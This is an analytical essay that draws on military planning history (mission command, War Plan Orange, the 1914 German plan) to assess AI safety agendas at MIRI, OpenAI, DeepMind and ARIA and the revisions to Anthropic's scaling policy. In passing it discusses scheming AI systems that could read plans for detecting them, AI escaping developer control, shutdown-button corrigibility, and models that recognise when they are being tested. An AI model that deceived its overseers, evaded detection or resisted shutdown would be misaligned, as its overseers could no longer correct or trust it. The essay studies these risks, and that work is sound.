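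This works only if officers interpret orders in the same way. When one regiment goes to the ford, its neighbours have to guess what it will do and cover its flank. Officers who have attended the same schools and exercises can often guess correctly. Prussia took decades to reach this point, and its army put the method into its regulations only in 1888, after three wars.

Even then, initiative could go wrong. In August 1870 Karl von Steinmetz, who commanded one of Moltke's three armies, moved across the path of another. His troops helped start a battle at Spicheren before Moltke wanted one. The Germans won, but the battle disrupted Moltke's hopes of trapping the French near the frontier. After further trouble, Steinmetz lost his command the following month, which shows that an army can remove a general who keeps ignoring the common purpose.

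### Why armies adopt it on paper

Many armies that endorse mission command do not practise it. The American doctrine of 2012 used the term for a philosophy, a set of tasks and a system of equipment and staff, so officers had different ideas of what it required. The 2019 revision again called the general activity "command and control" and kept "mission command" for the approach to it.

In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Stephen Townsend, then head of the army's training command, admitted that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere". Senior leaders thought that mandatory training had denied junior officers the chance to lead. In *Stifled Innovation?* (2002), a study for the Army War College, Leonard Wong found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory requirements into 256 available training days each year.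 That schedule leaves an officer little room to decide anything, whatever the doctrine recommends.

Small Wars Journal's *Empowering a Mission Command Climate* also faults mission command doctrine for being vague. Senior leaders still expected to keep considerable control while subordinates looked forward to more freedom, and the doctrine was loose enough for both to think it supported them. Eitan Shamir's *Transforming Command* (2011), which compares the American, British and Israeli armies, attributes much of the gap between doctrine and practice to each army's existing culture.

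Most of this evidence is testimony from people inside the armies, so it can't show how common the failure is. But the failure is plausible, because in peacetime a superior gets the blame for a subordinate's mistake at once, while the benefit of letting the subordinate practise making decisions may appear only in a war years later. A funder would reproduce the problem if it told its grantees to use their judgement and then asked for monthly reports against fixed targets.

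### War Plan Orange

The American plan for war with Japan, code-named Orange, is a strong example of a long-range plan that proved useful. Edward Miller's *War Plan Orange* (1991) traces it from about 1906. The plan's central idea changed little over the years. Japan would start by seizing the Philippines and other American possessions in the western Pacific. The American fleet would then fight its way across the ocean and blockade and bombard Japan until it gave in.

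The planners argued for decades about the middle stage. Some wanted the fleet to sail for Manila at once, while others thought it would arrive worn out, with no dockyard to repair it and enemy bases behind it. This concern grew after Japan took over Germany's Pacific islands in the First World War. By the mid-1930s the cautious side had largely won, and the plan was to capture one group of islands after another and build bases along the way.

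By December 1941 the United States had formally replaced Orange with a plan to fight several enemies, with priority on defeating Germany. Yet the war in the Pacific took roughly the course Orange had described. American forces took islands in the Gilberts in late 1943 and in the Marshalls and Marianas in 1944, and submarines and bombers severely damaged Japan's economy. Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, later wrote that officers had fought the war so often in games at the Naval War College that nothing surprised them except the kamikaze attacks.

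Nimitz exaggerated. The Orange planners had built the campaign around battleships, but aircraft carriers contributed most to winning it. They had not planned the long struggle for Guadalcanal or Douglas MacArthur's separate advance through New Guinea. They also did not foresee that the war would end after two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war.

The plan was useful partly because it exposed what the armed forces lacked. Tracing a route across the Pacific showed that marines would have to storm defended islands and that the fleet would have to carry its own fuel and repair yards. The Marine Corps started studying such landings in the early 1920s and had a manual for them by 1934. The armed forces still needed those skills after the plan's timetable and choice of ships had become obsolete. Similarly, the AI Futures Project discovered the need for verification technology only when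 it wrote the scene in which two governments sign a deal.

Orange was also an easier planning problem than AI. The geography was fixed, and the planners knew who the enemy would be. They produced many versions over more than thirty years, so some resemblance to the real war was likely. Once the United States was building ships far faster than Japan could, even a mediocre plan might have succeeded. Orange shows that a long-range plan can identify useful capacities, but a single success is weak evidence of how often such plans will do so.

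### The German plan of 1914

Germany's plan for 1914 is the usual example of planning gone wrong. In the familiar account, Alfred von Schlieffen, who was retiring as chief of the general staff, left a precise plan in the winter of 1905–06. Nearly the whole German army would sweep through Belgium and around Paris, destroy the French army within weeks, and then turn on Russia. His successor, the elder Moltke's nephew, weakened the sweep and lost the war's first campaign at the Marne.

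The memorandum in German History in Documents and Images' *The Schlieffen Plan* (1905) makes confident predictions about other countries. It predicts that Germany could reach an agreement with the Dutch, that the Belgian army would withdraw to Antwerp, and that Liège would need only watching because the Belgians meant to keep a small garrison there. The elder Moltke had been more cautious about a war on two fronts. According to StrategyPage, his first plan after 1871 assumed that France would begin on the defensive, and he proposed to make his main effort in the east. In 1890 he warned that the next war might last seven or even thirty years.

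Historians disagree about what Schlieffen's memorandum was for. After the First World War, former staff officers praised it as a plan for victory that the younger Moltke had spoiled, which protected the general staff's reputation. Gerhard Ritter published the text in 1956 and argued that it had always been a reckless gamble. In *The Schlieffen Plan Reconsidered* (1999), Terence Zuber argued that there had never been a Schlieffen plan. The memorandum used divisions that Germany did not have, so Zuber read it as an argument for a larger army, and thought the real war plans relied on counter-attacks closer to the frontier. Terence Holmes and Robert Foley, among others, replied that Schlieffen had meant it seriously and that later planning developed from it. The dispute has lasted partly because bombing destroyed most of the army's archives in 1945.

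Few historians doubt that Germany intended a large offensive through Belgium in 1914, though they disagree about how closely it followed Schlieffen's memorandum. The younger Moltke had decided not to cross the Netherlands, so his troops had to pass through a narrow gap at Liège. He planned to seize the city within days of mobilisation, which left diplomats almost no time. In 1913 the general staff also stopped preparing a separate deployment against Russia.

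On 1 August 1914 a mistaken report from London suggested that France might stay out of the war, and the Kaiser wanted to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that it was impossible to improvise the deployment of a million men. A former head of the army's railway section later wrote a book to show that the trains could have done it. Either way, Moltke had no current plan for deploying the whole army east. The elder Moltke's detailed timetables had given Prussia an advantage in 1870, but in 1914 the same kind of timetable covered only one way of starting the war. Having only one plan was a bigger problem than how detailed it was. Maintaining a second deployment plan would have taken staff time every year, and the plan would probably never have been used, which is normal for work done to keep an option open.

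The campaign is weak evidence against rigid plans, because German commanders departed from theirs. Alexander von Kluck, whose army was on the outer edge of the sweep, turned to pursue the retreating French and passed east of Paris, exposing his flank to an attack from the city. Moltke was in Luxembourg with poor communications and often did not know where his armies were. Kluck took the kind of initiative that Prussian doctrine encouraged, but without the shared information it depends on.

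### Where "theory of victory" came from

The term "theory of victory", which Convergence Analysis applied to AI, became prominent in writing about nuclear war. In *Nuclear Strategy: The Case for a Theory of Victory* (1979), the strategist Colin Gray complained that American planners knew how to destroy Soviet targets but could not explain how this would end a war on acceptable terms. Gray suggested attacking the Soviet leadership's means of controlling the country, hoping the state would collapse, while missile defences and civil defence limited the damage at home.

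A year later, in *Victory Is Possible*, Gray and Keith Payne estimated that a good offensive strategy combined with such defences could hold American deaths to about 20 million. Many readers found this appalling, and the historian Michael Howard attacked the idea that such a war could serve any sensible political purpose. Gray's question was still fair, since a list of targets doesn't explain how a war ends. But the answer depended on how a government would behave under nuclear attack, which nobody could test, so a theory of victory could be complete without being sound.

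Strategists later used "theory of victory" for any account of how military action would produce the desired political result, including in conventional and limited wars. Brad Roberts's *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue* (2020) compares America's theories with those of its rivals, since each side is trying to defeat the other's. In AI safety, victory means a condition that people have to maintain, not an enemy's surrender. The term still carries the assumption that one actor chooses the strategy and commands the forces, as the government Gray was writing for did.

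### What carries over to AI safety

Mission command depends on a common purpose that it can't supply, and AI safety has no commander to set one. A treaty campaign may want all frontier development to stop, while a company's safety team wants its employer to reach the frontier first and behave well there. If each takes the initiative in pursuing its own aim, their efforts may cancel out, and nobody has the authority to remove either of them as Steinmetz was removed.

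A single organisation can still use it. The funder might tell its fifty experts that, within a day of a serious AI incident, every ministry they work in should know whom to call and what legal powers it has. One expert might write a manual and another might run exercises, and either could change method without asking permission. The funder would have to pay for them to train together first, and accept that some will choose badly. The experts' ministers would also have to agree, since the experts take orders from them, not from the funder. Between organisations, a narrower shared aim may be enough. For example, groups that disagree about a treaty can still agree to report incidents to one another.

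The comparison with a military enemy is only partly right. The Japanese navy studied American intentions and tried to defeat them, while an AI model's unexpected skill at chemistry is not a response to anyone's plan. Publishing a plan is therefore less dangerous when the difficulty is purely technical, and outsiders can help correct the plan. But companies and governments do respond to plans that would restrain them, and a scheming AI system would be a full adversary that could read published plans for detecting it.

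Moltke's advice to decide again after each battle depends on the army surviving to carry out new orders. If an AI system escapes its developer's control, the developer may not get another chance to decide, so more of the planning has to be done beforehand. A company can prepare in detail, as Moltke did with his train timetables, by settling who has the authority to shut a model down, testing whether the shutdown works, and rehearsing what staff will do if that person cannot be reached.

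## What became of AI safety research agendas

Several AI safety research agendas are now old enough for outsiders to compare their authors' promises with the results. The five below range from a yearly blog post to a British government programme. For each, it helps to ask what the authors promised, which assumption the rest depended on, how they would have known it was failing, what happened, and what people still use.

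Agendas end for different reasons, which can look alike from outside. Researchers may find that an idea doesn't work. An employer or funder may withdraw money, staff or computing power from an idea that nobody has properly tested. Or the researchers may learn something and change their aims, as a well-run organisation should. Only a failed idea gives a funder reason to avoid similar work.

### MIRI's theoretical programme

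*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda written for MIRI, argues that where mistakes could be catastrophic, theory has to come before the machines. It uses chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and replies. Nobody could build that player, but programmers needed the concept to design practical ones. MIRI set out to develop the same kind of theory for general intelligence.

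Soares and Fallenstein listed six research topics. One topic, logical uncertainty, concerns how a reasoner should judge mathematical statements it has not had time to prove. Another is how to design an agent that lets people correct it. In one toy problem, an agent has to shut down when somebody presses a button, without having any incentive to cause or prevent the press. Soares and Fallenstein promised only that progress on such problems would make it easier to build safe systems later. They were unsure whether anyone could solve the problems fully, and accepted that early work might turn out to be irrelevant.

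Outsiders could check whether anyone had solved the listed problems, but the agenda had no dates and no point at which MIRI would stop. Soares and Fallenstein expected the theory to help whether advanced AI came in ten years or a hundred.

In 2017 MIRI began a second programme, which it kept mostly secret and which became its largest effort. It aimed to build AI on foundations other than gradient descent, the method used to train almost all current models by adjusting their weights in small steps to reduce errors. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the programme had "largely failed". He could not tell whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Because MIRI had published so little, outsiders couldn't tell either, and they learned almost nothing about whether to try something similar.

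The admission did not cover the 2014 agenda. MIRI's theorists continued that work and in 2020 published Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings.

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan, and in 2023 turned to policy and public communication. According to its 2024 strategy update, it did so because its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public had responded better than they expected. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs was *Time* magazine's most-visited page for a week. MIRI still thought policy work very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan it knew of. One staff member dissented, arguing that in the longer run MIRI's advantage lay in research and that regulators would need technical work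 on safety standards.

The theorists left in June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in the time available. MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding. Abram Demski, one of the theorists, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. The discussions that led to this had taken up much of Demski's research time in the first half of the year. An organisation that often reconsiders its direction repeatedly loses research time in this way.

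MIRI's leaders thought the research was too slow, but nobody had shown it was wrong, and two years later it had a new sponsor. Demski, Scott Garrabrant and three others now form a team at Resolution, a non-profit launched in 2026 by researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing power it needs.

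Resolution's founders think theory can now move faster because AI can do some of it. As evidence, they cite an AI's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. In 2014, by contrast, Soares and Fallenstein chose their problems partly because they thought handing those problems to machines would be unsafe.

Jeremy Gillen, who announced the new team in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, is unsure how much AI will help. Gillen also expects the team's work, like most safety research, to be of little use if superintelligence comes soon, and considers delaying superintelligence a higher priority. MIRI ended the original team for a similar reason.

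MIRI now works mainly on how governments could halt the development of superintelligence, including through the draft international agreement, though it still supports a small amount of technical research. MIRI's *Announcing* (June 2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis, and reported six new papers by MIRI's governance team. One reader of the 2024 strategy update had wondered whether people recruited for technical skill could do this kind of work. MIRI kept its name, money and supporters when it changed purpose, but most of its theorists did not take up the new work.

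### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave a new team, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The team would first build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast computing power to run it at scale.

OpenAI planned to build it in three steps. First, other AI systems would help people judge work they could not judge alone, and those judgements would provide a training signal. Second, the team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Third, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI expected these priorities to change substantially as the team learned more.

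The plan assumed that people could align the first automated researcher well enough to trust its work, and that OpenAI would keep supplying the resources. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. The announcement set a final test, convincing other experts that the problem was solved, but no dated steps before 2027.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an article in *Fortune*, reported that the team never received anything close to the promised amount. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said anonymously that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to *Fortune*. Leike, who resigned that May, said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

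The promise was ambiguous. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The team might have expected 20 units a year for four years, or 5 a year, or 1 or 2 a year followed by a large final allocation. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team which it would be. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing until 2026 and still said it was keeping the promise.

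Five sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Another said the team had been short from the start. Sutskever stopped working with the team after the dispute over Altman, which left it without the only person influential enough to argue for its share. After OpenAI closed the team, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would rely on rigorous testing and close feedback from its current models.

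Superalignment is the clearest case of an agenda that lost support. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but never had the resources to test its larger idea.

Others have since tested part of it. In 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them and shared the results. The best methods reduced all ten behaviours, including on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

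Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, covering seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each AI result was the best of about 150 attempts. Even so, the agents cost roughly $4 an hour, against $150 for a human researcher, so the same budget pays for many more attempts by agents.

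These experiments used problems that a benchmark can score. The Superalignment team's hardest problem was supervising AI on work that people cannot judge. Chen and colleagues point out that an automated researcher's mistakes in such work could go unnoticed. Automated researchers now do some of what Sutskever and Leike hoped for, but the experiments do not show that people could trust them to align a superintelligence.

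OpenAI still does alignment research. Its job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes a team that trains models to follow instructions and admit their failures. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that in early 2026 the company broke up a separate seven-person group that promoted its mission. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. Some of the people who ran that fund later started Resolution, where Demski and Garrabrant now work.

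### Wentworth's yearly plan

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, has published a post on his AI alignment plan around the end of every year since 2021. In *The Plan – 2023 Version*, the first step is to clear up basic confusions about what agents are and how minds form abstract concepts. This should make interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, work reliably. Researchers would then look for a good goal among an AI's own concepts and redirect the AI's planning towards it.

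The last step assumes that an advanced AI will form concepts people can recognise and will have a distinct planning process that somebody could redirect toward a new goal. If its planning is spread throughout the network and mixed with its other computation, there may be no separate process to redirect.

The plan has had one important change. When Wentworth published the first version in December 2021, he gave it a better than even chance of working in time, with a rough median of 10 to 15 years until advanced AI. Its second step was to build an AI that correctly learned human values. By 2023 he had replaced value learning with the search through the AI's concepts. Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) says that little has changed since.

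Wentworth reviews his progress in yearly posts, which most agendas lack, but he grades his own work and the steps have no dates. Four years after the first version, the plan still began with sorting out confusions about agency. This could mean either that the plan is sound and the problem is slow to solve, or that the work is stuck. Wentworth also calls the sequence a "median happy trajectory", meaning a typical route by which things might go well, and discusses very different routes, so he is less committed to the individual steps than the title suggests.

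The plan costs little, and no large employer can cancel it. This gives basic research the time it needs, but it also means no sponsor regularly has to decide whether the work is still worth doing.

### Interpretability at Google DeepMind

Wentworth's plan needs much better interpretability than anyone has achieved. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, no longer expects to get that far. Researchers in this field try to reverse-engineer neural networks, much as a programmer might work out what a program does without its source code. Their most ambitious aim was to understand models well enough to guarantee their safety. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

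The ambition depended on networks being orderly enough for people to understand. In *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, an excerpt from the interview, Nanda says that full understanding "hasn't really panned out". He thinks models are too messy and sees no realistic way to understand them well enough to give robust guarantees.

In late 2025 his team explained its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers now choose a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that stands in for a real safety problem. They start with the simplest methods, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and invent new ones only when those fail. They can still follow their curiosity for a limited time, but they have to test what they find on a proxy task. Like the founders in Camuffo's experiments, they have to say what result would count as success.

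In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gives an example from Anthropic. A Claude Sonnet model could recognise that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Anthropic's researchers used steering, a simple technique that strengthens or weakens a pattern in the model's internal activity, and it was more effective than complex techniques.

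Critics think the team will now miss the most important discoveries. One reader replied to the team's post that nobody can say in advance how a major breakthrough will be useful, and imagined Newton or Darwin having to predict the effects of a theory they had not yet invented. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that looking inside a model takes extra effort, yet researchers must compare the results with those of easier methods that ignore its inner workings. It argues that only the methods that win this comparison survive, even if they explain nothing.

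This is the drift from exploration to exploitation that March described. A limit of a few weeks allows some curiosity, but it would have cut Darwin's research short. Still, if advanced AI is only a few years away, a theory that takes decades to become useful will come too late, unless AI speeds up the research. So the objection is stronger for people who expect long timelines or share the hopes for automated theory expressed in Resolution.

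Nanda's team changed its aims because its most ambitious idea had been disappointing. The team's judgement about feasibility is strong evidence, since Nanda helped found the field and had every reason to want the idea to succeed. But Wentworth's plan suggests another explanation, that interpretability will keep disappointing until somebody develops the missing theory of concepts.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

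The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, wanted to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees. Its Safeguarded AI programme centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check another AI's proposed actions using a mathematical model of, for example, a power grid. It would allow only the actions it could prove acceptably safe.

ARIA divided the work into technical areas. Technical Area 1 would build the tools for writing such models and proofs. In Technical Area 2, a non-profit would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 Programme Solicitation Call* scheduled this phase from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027, with technical milestones and quarterly reports. None of the other four agendas had such regular outside checks.

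ARIA cancelled the phase in late 2025, before it began. It moved the £18 million to the tools and began to focus on making society more resilient. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* gives two reasons for the change: frontier AI had progressed faster than ARIA expected, and timely international agreement on using a gatekeeper had become less likely.

The first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA (2025) said in an interview that power grids and water systems now rely on internet connections, which attackers with AI can exploit. An American military research programme had shown a decade earlier that engineers can make software much more secure by proving mathematically that it works as intended. AI may make such proofs faster and cheaper. Work on software also gives quicker feedback than work in most other fields, and shorter timelines made quick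 feedback more valuable.

Technical milestones would probably not have revealed either of ARIA's problems. A team could have met every target for 2026 while governments lost interest in the gatekeeper and commercial models overtook its own. ARIA noticed these problems because it looked at outside developments between phases. It could change course cheaply because it hadn't yet awarded the £18 million. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it had paid up to five teams for three and a half months to develop proposals, so the cancelled work came to at most 17.5 team-months.

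ARIA says its core mission, building a mathematical assurance toolkit, is unchanged. That is true of the tools, but in the original call ARIA promised to show that frontier AI techniques could produce AI systems with verifiable guarantees. Protecting a water company's software from hackers is a smaller goal. The revision looks sensible, but calling the mission unchanged makes it harder to see what ARIA gave up.

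### How the agendas compare

MIRI's 2017 programme has its own row, because MIRI judged it separately from the 2014 agenda.

| Agenda | Promise | Main assumption | Checkpoints | Outcome by late 2026 | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2014 theory | Theory that makes safe AI easier to build | Theory can arrive before the machines | Open problems, without dates | Lost support in 2024 because it was too slow | Ideas and several researchers, now at Resolution |
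| MIRI's 2017 programme | New foundations for AI | Alternatives to gradient descent are practical | None in public | Largely failed, for unknown reasons | Little that outsiders can see |
| OpenAI's Superalignment | Core problems solved by July 2027 | An automated researcher is trustworthy, and OpenAI supplies the computing power | Final deadline and a computing pledge | Lost support after ten months | Automated alignment research elsewhere |
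| Wentworth's plan | A way to give an AI a good goal | AI has recognisable concepts and a planning process that people can redirect | Yearly posts by its author | Continues, largely unchanged since 2023 | The whole agenda |
| Google DeepMind's interpretability | Near-complete understanding of models | Networks are orderly enough to understand | Proxy tasks, after the change | Strongest aim abandoned, work revised | The team and its simpler methods |
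| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | AI with mathematical guarantees | Governments agree on a gatekeeper in time | Milestones and reports for a phase that never began | Revised, with its largest machine-learning grant cancelled | Proof tools, now aimed at cybersecurity |

MIRI and ARIA changed course largely because AI was advancing faster than their work, and OpenAI's leaders withheld resources from the Superalignment team. None of these agendas ended or changed direction because it missed a scheduled milestone, so a funder who wants earlier warning should track a project's assumptions about outside conditions as well as its progress. For Superalignment, a useful check would have been whether the team had received its share of computing power by the end of 2023.

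Specialised agendas also left useful things behind. ARIA's proof tools suit a purpose its first plan did not emphasise, and MIRI's theorists were ready when a new sponsor appeared. Similarly, the skills War Plan Orange called for outlasted the plan's details. But the work and people that survived are easy to find, and nobody has counted the researchers who left the field when their team closed.

These cases cannot be used to estimate what share of agendas fail. They are a few well-known agendas with public records, whereas companies keep many research plans private and small projects that end quietly leave little to study. Most accounts come from the organisations themselves, and a manager has an obvious reason to describe a failure as a revision. The cases also overlap, because people and ideas moved between them.

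We also cannot observe what would have happened otherwise. Superalignment might have discovered little even with its full share of computing power. MIRI might have achieved more by turning to policy in 2017, or politicians might have ignored it until ChatGPT made AI a public concern.

### Safety work that is ready at any time

Google DeepMind's company-wide safety approach of April 2025 deals with uncertain timelines differently. It treats very capable AI by 2030 as plausible but not certain, and so calls for an "anytime" approach, with safeguards that the company could put in place quickly whenever it needed them. In computer science, an "anytime" algorithm can stop at any moment and return a usable answer, and the answer improves the longer the algorithm runs.

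The approach therefore focuses on measures that fit how companies already train and run models, such as using AI to help people check another AI's work, monitoring models for harmful behaviour, and restricting who can use dangerous capabilities. If such a programme stops after a year, the company keeps any safeguards the team has finished, whereas Superalignment might still have been far from producing a trustworthy automated researcher even with another year.

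Suppose a four-year project is worth 10 if its researchers finish it and nothing otherwise, while an anytime project is worth 1.5 for each year they complete, or 6 over four years. If the work has a 20 per cent chance of ending early each year, the four-year project is worth 4.1 on average and the anytime project 3.5. At 30 per cent, the averages are 2.4 and 2.7. The calculation is the same whether the arrival of advanced AI or an employer stops the work, so a team with an unreliable sponsor should prefer anytime work even if it expects advanced AI to be far off.

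The approach still assumes that AI will keep developing roughly along its present lines, without sudden large jumps in ability, leaving time to test safeguards on one generation of models before the next arrives. If a new kind of AI replaces today's, or ability jumps suddenly, safeguards that were ready for use may no longer work. The earlier criticism that eight conditions must all hold for the plan to succeed also still applies, because being able to start at any time doesn't make the safeguards sufficient.

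Resolution's founders think safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. In their view, methods that work on today's models reveal little about when they will fail. The companies have good reasons to prefer work they can use immediately, so a philanthropic funder can add more by paying for slower theoretical work that the companies neglect. The funder can reduce the risk by asking for usable results along the way and making part of the money conditional, as Coefficient Giving did with Resolution's last $52 million.

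## What became of AI companies' advance safety commitments

OpenAI could keep its Superalignment team short of chips without clearly breaking its promise to supply them, because it had never said when it would do so. An if-then commitment leaves less room for this, since the company states in advance both the condition and what it will do if the condition is met. Anthropic published an early example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It has revised the policy eight times since, most heavily as its models approached the conditions it had named.

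### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates the company's promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it has safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. To make this promise checkable, the company defined capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. It matched each threshold to a set of security measures and limits on use, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). It also promised to test its models regularly and, if one reached a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, to stop until they were.

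Nobody can test a model at every moment of its training, so the tests had to give early warning. Anthropic measured progress in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. It planned to test each time this had grown fourfold, and aimed for tests that would show a model still needed at least six times as much to reach the threshold. Effective computing power could then grow fourfold before the next test without a model that passed becoming dangerous.

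For biological weapons, the arrangement worked much as intended. Anthropic built filters that block dangerous requests and answers, paid outsiders to find ways around them, and tightened the security of its model weights. It put these ASL-3 safeguards into use in May 2025 and credits the policy with getting many departments to build them together. The promise therefore changed the company's behavior long before any pause was due.

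The early warnings were harder to deliver. In its review of the first year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that tests in one domain were not designed to show the sixfold margin. In October 2024 it doubled the longest interval between tests to six months and replaced the margin with informal estimates. Both changes made the policy easier to comply with, but Anthropic had also tried to measure the margin and found that the science was not good enough.

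Other early revisions are harder to judge. The original policy treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but from 2024 that ability led only to more testing. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders, eight days before releasing its first model under that standard. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, while few employees could steal a model. That may well be right, but the company could have worked it out much earlier.

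### What version 3.0 changed

By early 2026 the threshold that worried Anthropic most was for AI that can do AI research. On 10 February the company announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of the company's junior researchers, but said that this ability was becoming hard to rule out. Because models had already reached the top scores on most of the relevant tests, the finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy that set the threshold.

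Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Once models reach the threshold for automated research, it recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that even the most capable states could not steal its models. The developer should also show that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse the models, and that they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic itself promises to finish research projects on extreme security, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, assess its models' alignment, improve its attempts to break its own safeguards, and publish the results. It therefore commits mostly to carrying out specific work rather than to reaching the level of safety it recommends for the industry.

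Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes two kinds of document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable. The company does not treat these goals as hard commitments, but it promises to grade its progress publicly. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, must explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. In the August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. It then lists ways this could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes.

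Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a Risk Report is good enough. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models would create much of the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

Anthropic's promise to pause now appears only in an appendix and depends on its competitors. Anthropic will delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold and there is clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon. It will also delay if every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Neither promise applies if even one competitor at that level lacks strong safeguards, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it may still pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider it.

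Anthropic published four more versions by July. Version 3.1 clarified the threshold for automated research, 3.2 gave the Trust power to demand an outside review and veto the choice of reviewer, and 3.3 redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 changed the automated-research threshold again and narrowed staff access to unredacted Risk Reports from everyone with ordinary clearance to at least 200 people. It was still the latest version Anthropic listed on 2 December 2026.

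### The argument over the change

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses development to improve its safeguards while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace of development and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models, which might make the world less safe. Anthropic conceded in February that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

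The strength of this argument depends on how many rivals there are and how they react. Suppose three companies each add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. If one pauses and the others don't change, the total falls from 6 points to 4. For the pause to do harm, the other two would each have to add more than 3 points, an increase of half. With ten such companies, an increase of about 11 per cent by each of the other nine would be enough. Anthropic argues that a lone pause could backfire but does not estimate the size of this effect, so a reader can accept the reasoning and still doubt the conclusion.

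Other companies have made the same point. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, already had such an exception. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI promised safeguards before releasing any model with "High" capability in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, and during development for "Critical" capability. But it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announced the change and judged that overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

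Karnofsky, who had promoted if-then commitments in 2024, led the work on Anthropic's new policy and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that the company no longer seemed to be binding itself in advance. He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that the text had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had firmly promised to pause even if others did not. He also thought some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work.

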